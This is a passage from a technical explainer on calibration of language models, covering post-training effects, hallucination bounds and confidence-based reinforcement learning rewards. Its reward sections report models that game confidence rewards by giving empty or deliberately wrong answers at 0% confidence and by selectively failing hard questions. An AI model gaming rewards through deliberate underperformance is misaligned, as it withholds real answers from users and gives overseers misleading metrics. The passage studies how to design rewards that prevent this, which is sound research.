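Since w² is at most 1, the score falls by at least β². Clipping the corrected probabilities to between 0 and 1 can't raise the score. The right-hand inequality follows from the same expansion, because any gradual correction lowers the score by at most twice its average product with y − p, and that average can't exceed the smooth calibration error.

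Neither inequality can be tightened. If a model gives every answer 0.7 and is right 60% of the time, its gap is 0.01 and its smooth calibration error is 0.1, so the left-hand inequality holds with equality. The forecaster who says 0.49 before every failure and 0.51 before every success nearly reaches equality in the right-hand one. Gradual relabelling can move these forecasts only to 0.48 and 0.52, which lowers the Brier score from 0.2401 to 0.2304. This gap of 0.0097 is almost twice the smooth calibration error of 0.0049.

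Developers usually train networks on the log loss, and the result has to be modified to cover it. Suppose the true chances are 10% and 90%, and a model states probabilities extremely close to 0 and 1. Its smooth calibration error is about 0.05, but its log loss and the gain from relabelling both grow without limit as the probabilities move closer to 0 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues therefore relabel the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which a network computes just before it converts its output to a probability. If relabelling the logit can lower the log loss by at most 0.02, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. Logistic regression fails the test because its logit is always a straight-line function of the measurements, and a relabelled straight line is usually no longer straight.

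### When large networks have no easy gains left

A few extra layers at the end of a deep network can compute a gradual relabelling. If relabelling would noticeably lower the loss on new data, a developer could get a better model by adding the layers and training again. The developers of a state-of-the-art network have probably already made such easy improvements, in which case the network is nearly calibrated. Ordinary training also plausibly finds such corrections without the extra layers.

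Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this argument for an idealized form of training that minimizes the Brier score plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. If gradual relabelling adds at most one unit of complexity, the trained model has a post-processing gap of at most λ. With λ = 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Actual training does not minimize this sum exactly, and Błasiok and colleagues call the connection between their theorems and real networks heuristic.

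Calibration on new data depends on the loss on new data, not on the training loss. Suppose a network has memorized its training images and classifies all of them correctly. Raising its confidence from 99% to 99.9% still lowers the training loss, even if it gets only 75% of new images right. The post-processing gap can then be close to zero on the training images and large on new ones. Memorization is less of a problem for a language model that sees most of its text only once, since most passages are new to the model when the loss is computed.

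Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why some generations of neural networks have been well calibrated and others haven't. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that small networks were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that much larger image classifiers, fitted almost perfectly to small sets of images, were overconfident. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number fitted on separate data. Its success showed that a simple relabelling of the outputs could still reduce the loss after training. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that several newer image classifiers were well calibrated. They also found that architecture, meaning how a network's layers are arranged, made a large difference, so size alone doesn't predict calibration.

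### Calibration within groups as a by-product

A similar argument applies to multicalibration. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* considers all groups that a network with k nodes can identify from the question and the stated probability. It proves that a network with n nodes and the lowest possible Brier score for its size is multicalibrated for these groups to within √α, for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

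The proof again shows how to improve a miscalibrated network. If the network is miscalibrated on some group, attaching the small network that identifies the group, along with a correction, gives a slightly larger network whose score is lower by more than α. The best score for each size lies between 0 and 1 and never gets worse as the size grows, so such a small increase in size can lower it by more than α at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, some network with as many nodes as the original scores at most α worse than the enlarged one. It therefore scores better than the miscalibrated network, which cannot have had the lowest score for its size.

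With k = 100 and α = 0.0001, there are at most about a million unlucky sizes, or 0.1% of the sizes up to a billion. A developer can avoid them by adding a small penalty for each node. But the tolerance of 0.01 is again loose for small groups. A group that makes up a tenth of the questions could be off by 10 percentage points, and for a group that makes up 1%, the guarantee allows any error.

The theorem is also about the best network of a given size, not the one that training finds. The paper warns against reading it as a guarantee that training automatically makes a network fair, and an auditor still has to check the groups that matter.

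### Language models before and after post-training

Pretraining uses a proper loss, the log loss. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. If tokens given a probability of 70% followed only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss. Pretrained models are usually well calibrated in this sense. On a multiple-choice question, where the next token is the answer, the probability of "A", "B", "C" or "D" can serve as the model's confidence in that option.

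Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, often uses objectives that are not proper losses. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and these are the true chances of each being right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, sampling answers with these probabilities gets an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while always answering A gets 0.7. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

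OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) reported that the model's calibration got worse after post-training. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, extended that test to pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In most model families, instruction tuning increased the calibration error. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer for almost every question, so the probabilities no longer distinguished safe answers from doubtful ones. Mistral's models were an exception.

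Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their probabilities collapsed in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and were calibrated about as well as their pretrained counterparts, or better, although they wrote much longer answers. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but they had no access to the details, so they can't say which step of post-training matters.

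They also warn that a low calibration error can hide the collapse, since a model that puts 98% on every answer has no calibration error if it is right 98% of the time. On easy questions, a low error may therefore reflect only high accuracy.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with the log loss, were better calibrated over the meanings of their answers than a version trained further with direct preference optimization, which was significantly miscalibrated. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of replies of which one is preferred, and its objective is not a proper loss. This is one small model from 2023, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. The theory allows a model trained with some other objective to end up calibrated, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 may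 be examples.

A model can also have calibrated next-token probabilities and still state poorly calibrated confidence. When it writes "90%", the number is text, and pretraining rewards the model for predicting what a writer would have put there, which may have little to do with the model's chance of being right. Müller and colleagues found that models asked for a probability used a small set of mostly high numbers, and that these numbers showed no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions.

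### Why a calibrated model of text writes falsehoods

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, and a model can do this well and still write false statements. For example, a model that does not know someone's birthday is calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. But if it has to complete the sentence "She was born on...", it will almost always be wrong.

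Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about any model that writes text, even when the training text contains no errors. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of recognizing them. In the recognition task, half the examples are true statements drawn from real text and half are falsehoods drawn at random from all the plausible ones. If there are E plausible falsehoods, a language model can serve as a recognizer by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E. They prove that

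rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in recognizing) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often they occur in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from adding up the two kinds of recognition error:

- If the model accepts a falsehood, it writes that falsehood with probability above 1/E, while the falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the recognition test. Each such mistake therefore costs at least twice as much in writing.
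- If the model rejects true statements that make up, say, 20% of real text, these are 10% of the recognition test. A calibrated model must also write rejected statements about 20% of the time. At most V of the rejected statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of that 20% consists of falsehoods.

The term δ is small after pretraining for the same reason that the post-processing gap is small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the log loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. If δ were not close to zero, changing the factor would lower the loss, and training would probably have made such a simple adjustment already.

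For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, they connect the error rate to how often facts appear in the training text. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text would belong to people the model has not read about. A calibrated model writes about such people equally often and has to invent their dates. With N training examples and a share s of them seen only once, the bound for birthdays is

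error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with a probability of at least 99%. For s = 0.2 and N = 100 million, this comes to about 0.18 − δ. It can hardly be improved, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate in this case would be at most about 0.201.

The bound does not explain every falsehood. The capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, so s is zero and the bound gives no information, and models rarely get them wrong. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references also tend to appear more than once. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to models that represent the facts poorly. Their example is an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It must continue "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." in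 the same way, so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models on 10,000 statements about films to predict each item from the one before. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows the share of false statements to be lower than the share of facts seen once because miscalibration rose too.

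They then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They fine-tuned the language model T5-small on 10,000 invented biographies, about 28% of which appeared only once, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. The share of false statements fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct prompts stayed near its earlier level, though it would have continued to improve slowly without the repetition. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased the number of false statements, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

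Part of the gain probably comes from the model writing more often about the facts it has seen most, a risk Miao and Kearns acknowledge. This part of the gain does little to help someone who asks about a fact the model has seen only once.

A model that says "I don't know" is a better solution, but it must also depart from the text it learned from. If it declines to give a birthday where real text would give one, δ is large, and the bound then permits an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense. It can still state calibrated confidence in the answers it gives, but pretraining does not directly reward that, because the log loss on text depends on the probability the model assigns to the words, not on whether the answer is correct.

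## Rewarding an answer and its stated confidence in reinforcement learning

Pretraining does not reward a model for stating its chance of being right, so a developer has to do so in reinforcement learning. If the reward is only a proper score of the stated confidence, the model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. A weather forecaster can't do the equivalent, because the forecaster doesn't control the weather.

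### Deliberately wrong answers

Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, so the best possible reward is 0. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right that states 70% gets −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21 on average. If it writes nonsense and states 0%, it gets 0. The score is still proper, because neither answer would get a higher average reward with a different stated confidence. But propriety concerns only the confidence stated for a given answer, and the model also chooses the answer.

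In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that got 63% of a set of questions right and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy, Brier score and calibration error were all zero, so it would have looked perfect on the last two measures alone. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

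### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a point for a correct answer, so an answer with stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. This is the rule derived earlier by adding up answer-or-abstain bets with weight 2(1 − t).

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected point for correctness is p and the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

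p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

Stating confidence honestly makes the last term zero, so the expected reward is p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If diagnosis A has a 0.5 chance of being right and B has a 0.3 chance, then with honest confidence A earns 0.25 on average and B earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer, given with an honest confidence of 0, earns 0.

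Giving the squared error too much weight can favor deliberate errors over honest answers. If a developer doubles its weight to encourage better calibration, the expected reward of an honest answer is p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p. At p = 0.3 this is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. The table gives the expected reward of an honest answer under four reward functions. The deliberately wrong answer gets 0 under all four.

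| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the doubled penalty, a model gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 0.5. With the log score, the threshold rises to about 0.65.

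Even RLCR's reward discourages deliberate errors only if the stated confidence is reasonably accurate. By the formula, an attempt earns more than 0 only when q is less than 2p. A model that is right 40% of the time and states 90% earns 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. Until it learns to lower its confidence, it would do better by failing on purpose. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 2 would change −0.09 to 0.31 without affecting which confidence is best to report.

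### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked

Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They prove that the model can't gain by misreporting its confidence or by lowering its chance of being right if three conditions hold:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence c, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g.
- This common ratio is never positive, so the reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
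- As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The first two conditions make the rule proper, and the last one removes the incentive to fail. An honest model with chance c earns c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c) on average. The slope of this expression is

f(c) − g(c) + [c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c)],

and the first condition makes the bracket zero. The honest reward therefore rises with the chance of being right wherever a right answer pays more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises, the gap between them is smallest near c = 0, so that is the only place a developer has to check.

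RLCR passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at 0% confidence. Doubling the penalty makes it fail, because a right answer at 0% confidence then earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Every reward built by adding up answer-or-abstain bets passes, because a model that states 0% makes no bets and earns 0 whether its answer is right or wrong.

Adding a fixed bonus for correctness, however large, cannot repair the plain log score, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. A developer can still use the log score by scaling it down and clipping the confidence. For example, if a right answer earns 1 + ln(c)/ln(202) and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c)/ln(202), where c is the stated confidence, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one when confidences are kept above 1/203, or about 0.5%.

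When a reward fails the last condition, the model can exploit it and stay calibrated. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, but the expected reward for honestly stated confidence is higher at a 20% chance. The model can try to answer a third of the time, write gibberish otherwise, and always state 20%. It will then be right 20% of the time. Because the expected reward for honest confidence is a convex function of the chance of being right, the model gets the highest reward either by always trying its best or by always failing.

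### Hacking in small models

Tan and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, with rewards that meet the conditions and rewards that don't. One of their question sets was a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed two paragraphs at random from each question, which sometimes took away the information needed to answer. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 3B on that set:

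| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus shrunken log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

In relative terms, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the prediction that deliberate errors increase the reward most on questions the model is least likely to get right. Log rewards without a point for correctness reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four question sets. In one case the model replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

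This selective failure is harder to notice than a complete collapse because, as Tan and colleagues warn, overall accuracy may still rise during training as the model improves on easier questions. A developer should therefore compare the model's accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained only for correctness.

The theory does not predict well when hacking will happen. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to zero even on the easier problems, where a model trained for correctness was right 53% of the time. Early overconfidence may be the reason. A model that has a 0.53 chance of being right but states 90% confidence gets an average reward of about −0.24, so failing deliberately gets more reward until the model lowers its confidence. On the hard problems of another mathematics set, BigMath, the doubled penalty left accuracy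 at 32%, the same as training for correctness, although the theory predicts that the model would deliberately fail on most of them.

Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the log score. They gave a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. When they rewarded correctness plus the log score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When they replaced the log score with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log version was right 59.5% of the time, against 62.1% for RLCR, and showed no sign of reward hacking. But these test questions included all the paragraphs needed to answer them, so they might not have revealed a model that failed only when information was missing.

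Damani and colleagues think that hacking depends on the size of the model as well as on the data, and that larger models may be more prone to it. Their own models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues' largest had about 4 billion. The comparison of five scoring rules used a 120-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't help show whether size matters, because the model forecast news events that it could neither choose nor influence. If a small model doesn't exploit a bad reward, that is therefore weak evidence that a larger one won't, and a developer should use a reward that meets the conditions.

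### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Tan and colleagues varied the penalty for overestimates using a range of rewards that all meet these conditions. The rewards differ in how much weight they give each confidence level c. At the overconfident end of the range, the weight is proportional to 1/(1 + kc), so it falls as confidence rises. At the underconfident end, it is proportional to 1/(1 + k − kc), so it rises with confidence.

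For example, take k = 4 and a true chance of 0.6. Stating 80% lowers the expected reward about 1.5 times as much as stating 40% under the underconfident version, and about 0.7 times as much under the overconfident version. RLCR's reward is between the two and penalizes both errors equally. As k grows, the overconfident versions approach the correctness reward, which doesn't depend on stated confidence.

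The trained models mostly followed this order, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted replies lowered its accuracy. A developer who knows which kind of error a model tends to make can choose a reward to suit it, but the reward that most strongly favors underconfidence is the asymmetric rule described earlier, which reduced accuracy on DeepMath.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked both. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence. The researchers compared it with a model trained for correctness and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict whether that model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over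 six question sets not used in training.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
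| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it reduced the error by more than half, to 0.21, which is still large. Someone who used this model on a new subject could not assume that answers it gave with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time.

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from calibration. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's confidences did partly separate right answers from wrong ones, though. A right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) for the model trained for correctness.

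In mathematics, the separate classifier had a better Brier score than RLCR, 0.15 against 0.17, and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR needs only one model, and its advantage over the classifier was clearest on unfamiliar questions. Adding brief training on examples of uncertainty analysis improved RLCR's confidences in mathematics, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues found that this model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

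Writing an analysis improved calibration, but the reward had a larger effect. When RLCR's model skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its replies were less than half as long. The error of the model trained for correctness fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 when it wrote an analysis.

The gains varied between models. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Some question sets can also make a badly calibrated model look good. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model trained for correctness looked well calibrated because it always states a confidence between 85% and 100%.

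Damani and colleagues also checked the model's confidence without an answer key. They asked the model the same question many times, averaged its confidence in each different answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, so the model still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

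### Training only the confidence

A developer can also prevent hacking by not letting the confidence reward change the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions, then held each answer fixed and trained only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, with a clipped log score as the reward. The model gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose, because training never reinforces the words of the answer. The untrained model had a calibration error of 0.35. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training improved calibration substantially, and that the improvement carried over to commonsense and medical questions.

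This kind of training doesn't change how good the answers are. Damani and colleagues tested a similar method, using the Brier score on a model already trained for correctness. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error fell to 0.08. But the Brier score was 0.24, about what the model would get by stating 62% every time, and the confidences hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that training the answer and the confidence together may help with both, or that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point. Their model and scoring rule differed from those in *Rewarding Doubt*, so the result may not apply to it.

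*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's stated confidence with ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning samples one confidence, such as 90%, and scores it. ConfTuner takes the probability the model gives to every number from 0 to 100 at the point where it states its confidence, and minimizes the average Brier score weighted by those probabilities. If an answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

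Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on HotpotQA with a strictly proper loss, and the results differed widely. Calibration error on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's average error over that set and four others was 0.29.

### A small model compared with GPT-5

Wu and colleagues first tried stating random thresholds in the prompt, then turned to stated confidence. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, and their main reward is the same as RLCR's. They then compared the trained model with larger models, which they only prompted to state a confidence, on SimpleQA and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

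| | Trained 4B model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME: accuracy | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| BeyondAIME: AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| BeyondAIME: Brier score | 0.161 | 0.208 |
| BeyondAIME: Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | 0.239 | 0.218 |
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 5.8% | 43.8% |
| SimpleQA: AUC | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA: Brier score | 0.341 | 0.178 |
| SimpleQA: Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | 0.055 | 0.246 |

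On the mathematics problems, the small model was much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5's stated confidence was hardly more useful than its overall accuracy. Wu and colleagues emphasize a measure of how much withholding low-confidence answers improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all confidence thresholds. The small model scored about 0.80 on this logarithmic measure and GPT-5 scored 0.21, which means the ratio improved by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 started from a much better ratio, and after filtering it still had about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.5 for the small model.

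The SimpleQA results are weaker evidence for the claim that calibration is a transferable skill. Training on mathematics lowered the model's smooth calibration measure on these factual questions from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but worse than Grok 4's 0.31. However, its Brier score was six times what it would have been if the model had stated 5.8%, its overall accuracy, for every answer. Users would have been much better off relying on that accuracy figure than on the model's stated confidence.

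They also obtained a confidence estimate without asking the model to state one. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a reply will receive. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. On BeyondAIME this estimate had the best Brier score of any method they tried, 0.141, but on SimpleQA it was much worse than the stated confidence, 0.525 against 0.341.

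### How the optimizer can spoil a proper reward

Even a proper reward can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm changes it. GRPO, another common algorithm, subtracts the average reward of a group of replies from each reply's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division makes forecasts overconfident.

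Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. With the log score, 0.9 scores 0.25 more than 0.7 if the event happens and 1.10 less if it does not. On average it scores 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15, less than 0.7, so training should favor 0.7. But dividing by the spread of the group's scores makes every gain or loss the same size in a group of two. Because 0.9 scores higher 70% of the time, training favors it, and the same happens with any other forecast above 0.7.

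In larger groups the effect is less extreme but has the same cause. When most forecasts are above 0.5, their log scores vary more if the event does not happen than if it does. The division therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for a confident success, and the difference grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. With GRPO, the forecasts moved to 1%, the lowest available value, for categories with a rate below one half, and to 99%, the highest, for the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using the results of real experiments.

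| Algorithm | Simulated: ECE | Simulated: accuracy | Genes: ECE | Genes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each reply with the average of the others in its group, without dividing. Accuracy was almost the same for all four because it depends only on whether a forecast is above 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem. Removing the division fixes the problem because the remaining quantity is proportional to each forecast's true advantage.

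In these experiments, the model predicted events rather than whether its own answers were correct, but the same thing can happen with answers. If a model gives the same answer in every sample, the replies in the group are either all right or all wrong, just as all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division, so their results don't show how their rewards would perform under standard GRPO.

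## Scoring probability distributions over open-ended short answers

RLCR trains a model to give one answer with one confidence, but a user may also want to know the alternatives. Suppose someone asks where a little-known French painter was born, and a model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.25. The remaining 0.15 covers every other town. Nobody can list all the possible answers, and each can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris" and "She was born in Paris". A developer therefore needs a score that still works when the model's list omits the correct answer, and a way to decide which wordings mean the same thing.

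### A quadratic score for an open list

One score that works is

score = 2 × (probability listed for the true answer) − (sum of the squares of all listed probabilities).

The first term is 0 if the true answer is not on the list. In the painter example, the sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.0625 = 0.4225. The report scores 1.2 − 0.4225 = 0.7775 if the truth is Paris, 0.5 − 0.4225 = 0.0775 if it is Lyon, and −0.4225 if it is anywhere else.

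An answer listed with probability q adds 2q − q² to the score if it is true and −q² if it is false. This is RLCR's reward for a single answer, so the score is proper for the same reason. If the true chance is p, the answer adds p² − (q − p)² on average, which is highest when q = p. At that point it adds p², which is never negative, so the model gains nothing by leaving out a possible answer. The table shows the results when the true chances are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15.

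| Report | Truth is Paris | Truth is Lyon | Truth is elsewhere | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.6, Lyon 0.25 | 0.7775 | 0.0775 | −0.4225 | 0.4225 |
| Paris 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Paris 0.9, Lyon 0.1 | 0.98 | −0.62 | −0.82 | 0.31 |
| Paris 1.0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| Empty list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score equals 1 minus Brier's original sum of squared errors over all outcomes, with every unlisted answer counted as having probability 0. Counting unlisted answers this way barely changes the score. If the model had spread the remaining 0.15 evenly over 1,000 other towns, the squares of those probabilities would add up to only about 0.00002.

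### Why "something else" can't be an ordinary class

One option is to add "something else, 0.15" to the list and score it like any other answer. The report on the painter would then score 0.755 if the correct answer is Paris, 0.055 if it is Lyon and 0.3 − 0.445 = −0.145 if it is any other town, with an expected score of 0.445.

But a model that lists no towns and gives "something else" a probability of 1 would always score 2 − 1 = 1, the highest possible score, because the truth is never on an empty list. The score is still proper for any fixed list, but here the model chooses the list, just as a model trained only on the Brier score chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. If the person asking fixes the list, for example by naming the candidates in an election, "something else" can safely be an ordinary class.

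The log score has the same problem and some others. It needs a probability for whatever turned out to be true, and the report on the painter gives Marseille no probability of its own. A developer might try one of these remedies:

- Give Marseille a probability of 0. The score is then minus infinity, and one unlisted truth outweighs any number of good reports.
- Use the whole remainder, for a score of ln 0.15 = −1.9. An empty list then gets ln 1 = 0, the best possible score.
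- Divide the remainder among all the unlisted towns. The score is −8.8 if there are 1,000 of them and −15.7 if there are a million, so it depends on a number that nobody knows.
- Give every unlisted truth the same fixed penalty. The model then has no reason to leave any probability for unlisted answers. It does best by scaling its listed probabilities up until they add to 1, which here means reporting 0.71 for Paris and 0.29 for Lyon. This raises the expected score by 0.14 over the honest report.

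The log score still works if the model can supply a probability for any answer after the truth is known. Language models can do this for any particular wording, which leads to the first of three ways to obtain the probabilities.

### Three ways to obtain the probabilities

A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model splits "umbrella" into "um" and "brella", the probability of the word is the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" after "um". Adding the probabilities of every wording of the answer Paris gives the probability of Paris. This takes little computation and no random sampling, but the developer needs access to the model's token probabilities and a list of wordings. Any wording missing from the list makes the total too low.

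The shortfall can be very large. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read," each answered by a hundred people. Before fine-tuning, the probabilities that Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, gave to the answers on the survey's list almost always added up to close to 0 for each question. Some of the missing probability was probably on other wordings and some on answers that nobody in the survey gave, but the total doesn't show how much was on each.

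The method also works badly when the model reasons before it answers. The model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1. Damani and colleagues tested the average token probability of the final answer as a confidence for their model trained only for correctness. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.36, but it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.69. Calculating the probability of an answer before the reasoning began would require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that leads to it, which is impossible.

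**Sampling and grouping.** The developer can instead ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and use each group's share of the answers as its probability. This works without access to token probabilities and lets the model reason before answering, but 50 samples cost 50 times as much as one answer.

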